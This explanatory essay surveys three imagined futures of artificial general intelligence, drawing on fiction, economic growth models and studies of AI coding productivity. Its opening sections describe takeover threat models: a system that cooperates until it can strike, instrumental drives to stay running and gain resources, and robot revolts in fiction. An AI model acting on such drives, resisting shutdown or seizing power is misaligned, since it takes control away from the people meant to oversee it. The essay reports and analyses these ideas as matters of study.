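# Three stories about artificial general intelligence: abundance for all, the enslavement or destruction of humanity, and departure into space

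## The three storylines and what they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about everything a capable person can do with their mind. People have argued about what thinking machines would do to their makers since at least 1863. The details vary widely, but many of the answers are versions of three storylines.

In the abundance storyline, machines take over the work, from growing food and building houses to medical research, at almost no cost. Everyone ends up rich, or at least no longer needs to earn a living.

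In the storyline of enslavement or destruction, machines gain power over people. They may kill everyone on purpose, or as a side effect of an unrelated project. In the milder versions, humans survive as servants or pets.

In the departure storyline, the machine outgrows its makers without becoming hostile to them. It leaves, usually for space, where there is more energy and material, and people carry on without it.

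### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they include physical work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Read literally, that includes laying bricks and changing bandages. The difference matters because all three storylines require physical work, such as digging mines, which a system that matches people only at mental work can plan but not carry out.

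Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Amadori and colleagues use the word for a wide range of systems, from those that surpass the brightest human minds in all domains to those that surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference is large, because a system that can outthink any one person might still lose a conflict with eight billion people who have armies, courts and power switches.

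Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Those intentions need not be good, so an aligned system controlled by a tyrant does what the tyrant wants. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against humanity's will. Disempowerment is a broader term for humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, with or without a takeover or deaths. Amadori and colleagues describe routes to disempowerment ranging from a single system that cooperates until it can strike to a slow handover in which AI replaces people in one economic, political and social role after another.

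### The shared premises

None of the three storylines gets going unless machines pass human ability, act on goals (their own or their owners'), and command physical production.

The classic argument about ability comes from the statistician Irving John Good, in a 1965 passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good supposed a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, the better one could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. The argument leaves out how long each round of design takes, how much hardware and experiment it needs, and whether the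 gains shrink from one round to the next. It therefore can't establish how fast real systems improve, which has to be measured.

Machines may not need AGI to bring about abundance or subjugation. In *Three AI Futures* (Communications of the ACM), Peter Denning describes a scheme by the writer S. M. Sohn with four levels of automation. Machines first assist in a business, then fill business roles themselves, then run whole companies, and finally run the government. Sohn expects food, energy and goods to cost almost nothing by the end, without AGI at any level. Denning thinks this abundance is unlikely, but finds it quite plausible that the same path leads to "human subjugation by uncaring machines". If he is right, the authority people give machines could matter more than how intelligent the machines are.

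Under the premise about goals, the machines in the storylines keep working towards some state of the world over months or years, and change their methods when something gets in the way, unlike a pocket calculator, which gives its answer and stops. An owner may have chosen the goal, or it may have come out of training by accident. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A theorist who accepts it will expect some of the same behaviour wherever the goal came from.

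All three stories require machines to control physical production, the premise people most often skip. Abundance requires it because houses must be built as well as designed. A machine that killed the people who repair it would need it to keep running, and a machine that left for space would need factories that run where no human technician can reach them. In its full form, this control means a self-sufficient machine industry that can mine, build, power and repair everything it needs without human labour. Some versions of the stories require only partial control. A country could become very rich with machines that still depend on a few thousand human mechanics, and a machine could rule people because it needs them to maintain its power supply.

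### Where the storylines part

Grant the premises, and the endings still diverge over what the machine pursues, who controls it, and whether it stays.

*Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by the theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, shows how much the outcome depends on goals and control. Four of its five worlds form two pairs, with nearly identical technology within each pair. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI remains a tool and causes a revolution as large as the industrial one. In Futurama it reduces poverty and widens access to food, health care and education. In AI-Dystopia it enriches a tiny elite, extends surveillance, and removes an old protection against oppression, the ability of human subordinates to refuse orders. Aaronson and Barak add that people living in the same future might disagree about which of the two it is.

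The other pair is "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse". In both, AI systems no longer need human data, hardware or energy, and amount to an alien civilisation. In Singularia they act like benevolent gods and give people unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse they oppose human existence or are indifferent to it, and humanity dies out. In the fifth world, "AI-Fizzle", the premise about ability fails because progress stalls or good AI costs too much to use in most jobs.

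What a machine would pursue is also disputed, partly in the comments under that essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, objected there to the picture of a machine with one strange obsession, such as making paperclips. A machine could have thousands of desires, he wrote, and even if nine-tenths of them were easy to satisfy, the rest could still imply using up all the nearby galaxies. Barak answered that a thousand such goals come to much the same thing as one, and he wondered why a machine would have any goal that consumes everything. People have learned to conserve species and resources, he argued, partly because they cannot foresee what they may need later, and an AI would face an uncertain future too. This is a fair reply to the prediction of total extinction, but it is less reassuring about human freedom, since a prudent machine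 could keep a useful species alive without leaving it in charge of anything.

### Early statements

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote the oldest of the essays that people still cite. *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared as a letter in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863. In it, Butler asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it. The letter is partly a joke, with a long footnote on the rudimentary organs of the tobacco pipe, but Butler clearly argues that machines gain supremacy gradually, as more and more people spend their lives tending them, until man is to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

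Butler expected people to survive, and probably to live better as domestic animals than they had in the wild, although later writers often classify his letter as a story of destruction. He reasoned that machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, and so would look after people as a farmer looks after his cattle. He thought this would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He then called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and said that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

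The destruction storyline appears in the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), the English version of a work from 1920, begins with cheap labour, as the abundance storyline does. The factory's manager explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, and that the engineer who designed the robots left out every human quality that did not contribute to work. The factory sells robots by the thousand, and buyers also use them as soldiers. Then a scientist at the factory secretly alters the formula to make a few hundred of them more human, and these lead a revolt. The robots win easily because they far outnumber people and already carry the weapons. They kill everyone except one man, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

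The builder, whom the robots spared, cannot reconstruct the lost formula for making them, and even the best robots wear out in about twenty years. The only way out comes in the epilogue, when two of the humanised robots turn out to be a new Adam and Eve. Capek's robots act as if they had a self-sufficient machine industry, but they still depend on humans. Butler had relied on that dependence to keep humans safe.

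Newspapers had taken up the theme by the time real computers existed. Oxford University Press (2018) collects press comment on the machines of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. One writer imagined humans going extinct as "victims of their own brain products". Others foresaw people reduced to watching dials for an aristocracy of super-minds. Reporters who saw a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

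In 1951 Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel in which a fictional people ban machinery for fear of this. Writers on AI risk often quote the line as a warning from the founder of the field. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's manner of arguing, places it next to his remarks about intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs to a machine. He may well have meant it, but he was also needling his audience, so the line is weak evidence of what he thought likely.

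Good is harder to assign to one storyline than Turing. People remember him for warning that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention man need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good held both the hope and the fear, and only the condition that the machine be docile separated them.

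The best-known fiction about abundance is probably Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began to appear in 1987 and portray a spacefaring society where advanced machines live alongside people and nobody goes short of anything. In Jack Williamson's earlier story "With Folded Hands" (1947), people also have plenty, but they lose their freedom. Robots with orders to serve people and guard them from harm do all the work, and then forbid every human activity that carries a risk.

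The departure storyline is newer and less developed than the other two. It is usually traced to Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV". *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, an encyclopedia survey, describes Golem as a supercomputer that stops helping people to win wars because it considers war and violence illogical. By the end of Lem's book the machine has fallen silent, and the humans can only guess why. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an operating system tells the man who loves it that it and others of its kind are leaving. Both machines withdraw to somewhere people cannot follow, but not into outer space. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were the ones who made a serious case for space as the destination.

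How common are these themes? Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, fictional and nonfictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity;
- a life free of work, and becoming redundant;
- machines that fulfil one's desires, and people who no longer need each other;
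- power over others, and machines that turn against their makers.

The abundance storyline draws on the first three hopes, and the last fear is the uprising in *R.U.R.* None of the hopes or fears concerns a machine that goes away, which suggests departure is a minor theme. But Cave and Dihal were sorting by what people want or dread from AI, and a machine that simply left might fit neither group. The eight categories also don't show whether hopes or fears come up more often. The researcher Beth Singler complains in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia. Engineers seem to borrow selectively from that fiction. Omar Mubin and colleagues examined 121 mentions of famous fictional robots in engineering papers and classed 60 as utopian, 40 as neutral and 21 as dystopian.

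### Other ways of dividing the futures

The three storylines are a convenient grouping, not an established theory, and other people have divided the same material differently. The physicist Max Tegmark has the longest well-known list, with twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes each in a line or two. The right-hand column below, which is not Tegmark's, shows which of the three storylines is nearest to each scenario.

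| Scenario | What happens | Nearest storyline |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Abundance |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Abundance, under machine rule |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace with a guaranteed income and no property | Abundance |
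| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents the creation of any other and otherwise interferes little | None |
| Protector god | A hidden AI raises human happiness and lets people feel in control | Abundance, loosely |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Abundance, if its controllers share |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity by a method nobody understands | Destruction |
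| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Destruction, with consent |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some unhappy humans around | Enslavement |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | None |
| Reversion | Society goes back to life before modern technology | None |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means first | None |

In the last three rows, nobody builds a superintelligence. The threefold list deliberately leaves out this possibility because it starts from AGI. "Enslaved god" is harder to classify. It reverses the usual enslavement storyline, since people control the machine, and its outcome for most people depends entirely on who has that control.

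Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to automate AI research, so that a small lead grows into one that rivals cannot close. They expect the leader to turn this advantage into weapons, such as missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that disable retaliation, and then to be able to neutralise everyone else easily. Believers in the extinction doctrine agree with most of this, including the pace, but deny that the leader can control what it has built. They expect humanity to die out or lose power for good. The replacement doctrine covers both optimists and pessimists who expect AI to do some or most human work without overturning the economic and military order. Some of them foresee almost complete automation, with people taking part in the economy only as consumers and owners of capital.

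None of the three storylines fully covers the dominance doctrine, in which humans use an obedient, well-aligned machine to conquer the world. The outcome is partly abundance (for the winners) and partly enslavement (for everyone else), and a reader who thinks only of machines turning on people will miss it. The replacement doctrine is less radical than the abundance storyline, because its adherents expect a recognisable economy to survive.

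Denning's column also describes three futures, though not the same three. One is Sohn's utopia. Another is "Agentic AI", the business world's hope that swarms of software agents will take over drudgery. The third is "the Merger", which Denning takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to combine into a new species and dates the singularity to 2045. A merger fits none of the three storylines, since they all assume that people and machines remain separate. The physicist John Preskill raised the same gap with Aaronson and Barak when he asked where their cyborg world was. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged inside Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither.

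Tegmark's twelve scenarios, the three doctrines, Denning's three futures and the five worlds all leave out departure, although Aaronson and Barak warn that their five worlds are extreme cases and that the real future may match none of them. The doctrines nearly rule departure out. In a heading in their account of the extinction doctrine, Amadori and colleagues call out-of-control superintelligence "incompatible with human life". A machine that escaped all human control, went off to the asteroids and did no harm would be a counterexample. The three storylines also don't exclude one another. A machine could make its owners rich for twenty years, then leave Earth, stripping it for materials as it went.

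## How machine labour could produce abundance

In the abundance story, software takes over mental work such as design, bookkeeping and research, and robots take over physical work such as picking fruit and wiring houses. Machines then start making more machines, so the supply of workers no longer depends on how many people are born and trained. Producers no longer pay wages, so prices fall towards the cost of energy and materials, and output grows far faster than it ever has.

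Heads of technology companies have used images to describe the mental work AI could do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Restrepo (2025) borrows the phrase in *We Won't be Missed*. According to Peter Denning's column in *Communications of the ACM*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, compares AI to a time machine because it can bring about in seconds a future that would otherwise take a lot of work.

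Neither image covers physical work such as mining copper. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI can do this work. He defines AGI as a recipe for turning computing power into any kind of useful work, and where necessary he uses "computing power" to mean a bundle of computation and energy that also powers machinery.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts labour's share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, at about two thirds. If wages vanished from every price and nothing else changed, goods would cost roughly a third of what they cost now. The remaining third pays for machines, buildings and land, and most of it shrinks only if machines themselves become cheap. The writer S. M. Sohn expects food and energy to cost almost nothing, which would therefore require machines that make machines as well as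 free labour.

*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, describes how an AI that could do all the labour of making computers could in effect produce itself. Its numbers might then grow exponentially. The review found no research estimating when this might happen, although one researcher had looked at fully automating the assembly and testing of chips.

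### Why growth might explode

An ordinary economy can turn its output into more machinery, but it can't turn its output into more workers, at least not quickly. With machines that substitute for people, it could. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds its main argument on this difference, and writes output in a very simple form:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

Here *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes the machine workers, and *A* is the level of technology. In the standard models of research and growth, doubling every input more than doubles output, because the extra researchers also find new ideas that everyone can use. An economy that reinvests part of its output in machine workers therefore grows faster and faster.

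If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before (sixteen years, then eight, then four), any number of doublings will fit within 32 years. Output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can do that, so the useful question is how far growth would accelerate before something ran short. The same review also derives explosive growth from models without increasing returns. It acknowledges that anyone who thinks good institutions drive growth should be less confident that adding labour is enough to produce such growth.

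A common benchmark for explosive growth is 30% a year. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% for 150 years. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth, and in less than three at 30%. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* reports that in 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson gave a better than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% by 2100.

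### The work that machines leave undone

The main objection concerns whatever machines cannot do. Economists study it by dividing production into tasks and combining them with a constant-elasticity function:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = a_i K_i + b_i L_i$$

*Y* is total output, *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* done, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the importance of that task. Machines (*K<sub>i</sub>*) and workers (*L<sub>i</sub>*) can each do it, with productivities *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>*. The equation on the right adds their work together, so within a single task a good enough machine replaces a person outright.

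How far an abundance of one task can raise output depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below one, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a severe shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited cooking and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can handle. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like the waiter's "weak links". Even if every other task were done in infinite quantity, the one remaining task would keep output finite. When *σ* is one or more, an infinite amount of a single task is enough to make output infinite.

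In the strictest case, tasks combine in fixed proportions (*σ* = 0). An economy with 100 hours of labour spends 90 on work that machines can learn and 10 on work that only people can do, and it produces one unit of output. Machines then take over the 90 hours at no cost. If the people who did that work stop working, output stays at one unit, because the other 10 hours still support only one unit. If they all move into the work that only people can do, the hours spent on it rise from 10 to 100, and output rises tenfold. It cannot rise further, however good the machines become. With 99% of the work automated, the limit is a hundredfold, and it disappears only at 100%.

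But fixed proportions are a harsh assumption, and relaxing it changes the limit a great deal. The table applies the formula to an economy where labour is initially the only input, all tasks matter equally, and machines then do 90% of them in unlimited quantity.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move into the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10 times |
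| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

So whether near-complete automation makes people somewhat richer or vastly richer depends on whether the elasticity is closer to 0.3 or 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which produces surprisingly small gains in their thought experiments. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If AI did everything that software now does with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. If AI did half of all paid labour, roughly the share that people could do remotely at a computer, GDP would rise by 18% at 0.3 and more than triple at 0.75.

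These figures correspond to the middle column of the table, since Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of all other work fixed. Office workers who retrained as electricians and carers would raise the gain, so 18% is a poor guide to the effect after twenty years of adjustment. It is a better guide to the first few years, before laid-off workers have had time to retrain.

### Forecasts with weak links

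In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both estimates are about the gradual adoption of AI that existed at the time. Economists have since turned to models in which machines can eventually do nearly everything.

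Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Machines get better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, and the gain comes from moving more tasks to them.

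The paper's main weakness is its measurement of the share of tasks that machines had taken over, which came from ChatGPT's research tool and which the paper itself calls "heroic". If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and much of the historical argument would no longer hold.

In their forecasts, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. In the more radical scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, and becomes infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do every task.

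Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. If they can, growth explodes, but if people must always do some tasks, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. Under the historical pattern, the two cases look the same for 75 years, so people living in 2050 could not tell from the growth statistics which one they were in.

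Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) contrasts forecasts of this kind with those of AI researchers and chief executives, who expect large effects on growth within decades or even years. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, puts growth in the fastest of Jones's scenarios at 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is partly about dates. Someone could accept every equation in Jones and Tonetti and still expect explosive growth if they believed that machines would soon learn tasks that, on the historical trend, people would keep doing until the next century. The economists have data on that trend and the optimists have a reason to think it will break, but the growth data can't show in advance who is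 right.

### Models in which the bottlenecks give way

Other economists have looked for conditions under which growth explodes despite weak links. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek model innovation as a network in which progress in one field feeds the others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their work as saying that a singularity is possible even with bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

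*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a different route, in which economic activity produces data that helps machines take on more tasks. More data or more capital alone gives finite growth, but together they can make output unbounded in finite time. Machines and people are still complements at any given moment, but machines keep taking over tasks until people have very little left to do. This answers the tenfold example, which holds the machines' share of tasks at 90%.

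A similar argument applies to Good's "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress in capability, which lets AI do more of the tasks in AI research, from progress in efficiency, which lets the same hardware run more automated researchers. Each has a rate of return, which is the number of times that kind of progress doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If either rate is below one, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round requires, and growth eventually slows.

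When capability lags, the automated researchers become very fast at their share of the work, but the humans' share limits progress. When efficiency lags, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and that cannot sustain exponential growth in a model where ideas get steadily harder to find.

How high these returns are is an open question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future research an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included. The models therefore show what an explosion would require, but not that those requirements are met.

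Restrepo drops the weak-links models' assumption that every task is essential. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and his candidates include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality and academic economics, is "supplementary". People may value it, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work, and people may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) summed this up by saying that most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing.

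In Restrepo's model, output then grows exactly as fast as computing power, and he stresses that this produces no singularity. Growth could still be very fast. By his figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. An economy growing at that rate would fall just short of the usual benchmark for explosive growth. But "computing power" in his model also covers the energy and machinery for physical work, and power stations and mines have never multiplied as fast as chips. If they limited output, growth would be much slower.

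*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) also attacks the argument on its physical side. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things most people find easy, such as walking over rubble or folding a shirt. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. If computing power is limited, human labour also remains necessary when automating such a task is possible but takes a very large amount of it. Restrepo excludes the impossible case by defining AGI as able to do all work with a finite amount of computing power. His conclusion therefore applies to a world where robotics has succeeded, and it provides little evidence about how soon that might happen.

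Weak links also delay abundance more than they delay harm. Jones notes that large gains require nearly all the links to be strong, whereas breaking one can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not make everyone rich, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### Goods that stay scarce

Even if the whole chain works, some things would still be in short supply, most obviously energy and materials, whose cost sets a lower limit on prices. Land is also a fixed input. Robots might be able to build a tower block in a week, but they can't make more land within walking distance of the Eiffel Tower. If everything else gets cheap, people have more money left to bid for that land, and its price rises. Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled how fixed inputs like this could hold back growth even as AI approaches AGI.

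Status is scarce by definition, because only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth of anything. Machines could give everyone a better house than a duke had in 1800, but people who care about having the best house in town would still compete for it, since not everyone can have it.

Human services are harder to judge. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that they think machines are unlikely to take over for decades:

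- calming an old person with dementia who wakes up confused at night
- replacing the wiring in a renovated house
- looking after a kindergarten class
- settling the terms of a sensitive business deal
- competing in professional sport

The list mixes different reasons. Rewiring an old building is hard for a robot, but better robots might manage it. Sport is different because audiences pay to watch humans, such as sprinters, compete.

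Restrepo is sceptical about the "human touch" in the cases between these. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that many people would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child superhuman medical care because it lacked warmth. He is probably right about medicine, since most people go to a doctor to get better. The argument is weaker for a friend, a priest or a grandparent, where the service can't be separated from the person who gives it.

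Work still done by people would take up a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so its price rises relative to goods that machines make ever more cheaply. In a rich society, food and clothing might therefore be almost free while rent and good tutors are expensive.

### What has happened to output so far

Software is the best place to test the first step of the chain, because AI entered programming early and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review. The study covers 802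 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

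He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the target and found little. The median pull request got larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But they had no measure of how useful the added code was. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

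Average spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. Machine labour therefore costs money, though still much less than a programmer's salary. Work also piled up at the review stage, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

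Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed this piling-up through to finished products. They matched developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, who had started using AI with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The sample covers more than 100,000 people, and the gains shrink as the measure gets closer to something a customer could use:

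| Measure of output | Level after adopting all generations of AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, and is some of the best direct evidence for weak links. Demirer and colleagues warn that software may not be typical of other work, and that they could judge quality only indirectly.

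They also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, and rose sharply in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor, or people had no spare time to find and use them. If the second explanation is right, human attention is also a scarce good.

The bottleneck may shift, however. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This crude measure of quality misses many kinds of defect, but the result suggests that machines can take over a bottleneck task, as models of more explosive growth require. An elasticity estimated while people still did most of the checking doesn't show how quickly that can happen.

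AI's effects are smaller when measured further from the individual programmer's work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish on GitHub, and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in companies around the world, conducted in May and June 2026. While 80% of them thought AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Some 6% called the effect significant and put it at 5% of earnings or more.

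These are opinions rather than accounts, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports a similar result from a separate survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia: 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% saw no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

Some of the productivity gain may be missing because work has shifted to other people. Denning complains that office automation often makes a service department more productive by making its customers do more of the work, and the company's overworked code reviewers may be another example. Some of the gain may also be yet to come. According to He and colleagues, the large investments in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people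 make decisions.

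## Who would receive the abundance

High output doesn't by itself make any particular person rich. People get a share of it by earning wages, owning something that brings in income, or receiving it from others. If machines do the work, few people can earn much in wages, so most depend on what they own and what others give them.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. Machines then raise output to 1,000 units, but the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages fall by a sixth, from 60 units to 50, even though output has grown tenfold. The last column of the table adds a levy of 10% of output, paid by the owners of machines, companies and land and shared equally among everyone.

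| | Before | After | After, with the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 950 | 850 |
| Equal payments to all | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The levy raises as much as the whole economy used to produce. If the population hasn't changed, each person receives the old average income, including profits, before earning anything. The owners still have 21 times what they had before. The example assumes that the levy doesn't shrink output and that someone is able and willing to collect it.

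### How far labour's share could fall

Wages in the example would hold steady if labour kept 6% of output, so the effect on wages depends on how far labour's share falls. Some of the optimists Amadori and colleagues survey don't expect AI to replace most workers entirely, because earlier waves of automation created new jobs and industries as they destroyed old ones.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why this protection might end. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40% because tools need workers to use them. A worker gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and the wages of people who can use them rise. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more unequal until a war or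 a spendthrift heir interrupts the trend. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because he underestimated how strongly falling returns and rising wages counteract that trend. But robots that work without people would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

The economist Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. For capital to grow forever, its return must always cover wear, plus the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner and investors want compensation for the loss. Albrecht thinks capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and then level off.

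If output still rose tenfold, a labour share of 30% would raise total wages from 60 to 300 without any redistribution. Albrecht's objection is a strong argument against treating a collapse in wages as inevitable, but it is weaker against the full version of the abundance story, which assumes machines that can do everything and build one another. Total wages could also rise while a small group of workers was well paid and a large group had no work.

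### If ownership stays narrow

Without redistribution, the gains go to whoever owns the machines. Trammell and Patel measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all American income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75.

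They expect a worse outcome because people own different mixes of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot factory. About 42% of Americans own no stock at all. The newest firms are often private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The rich also save more and earn higher returns, and a poor person could no longer catch up by getting a good job. Poor countries would face a similar problem, since they have caught up mainly by combining underused labour with imported machines.

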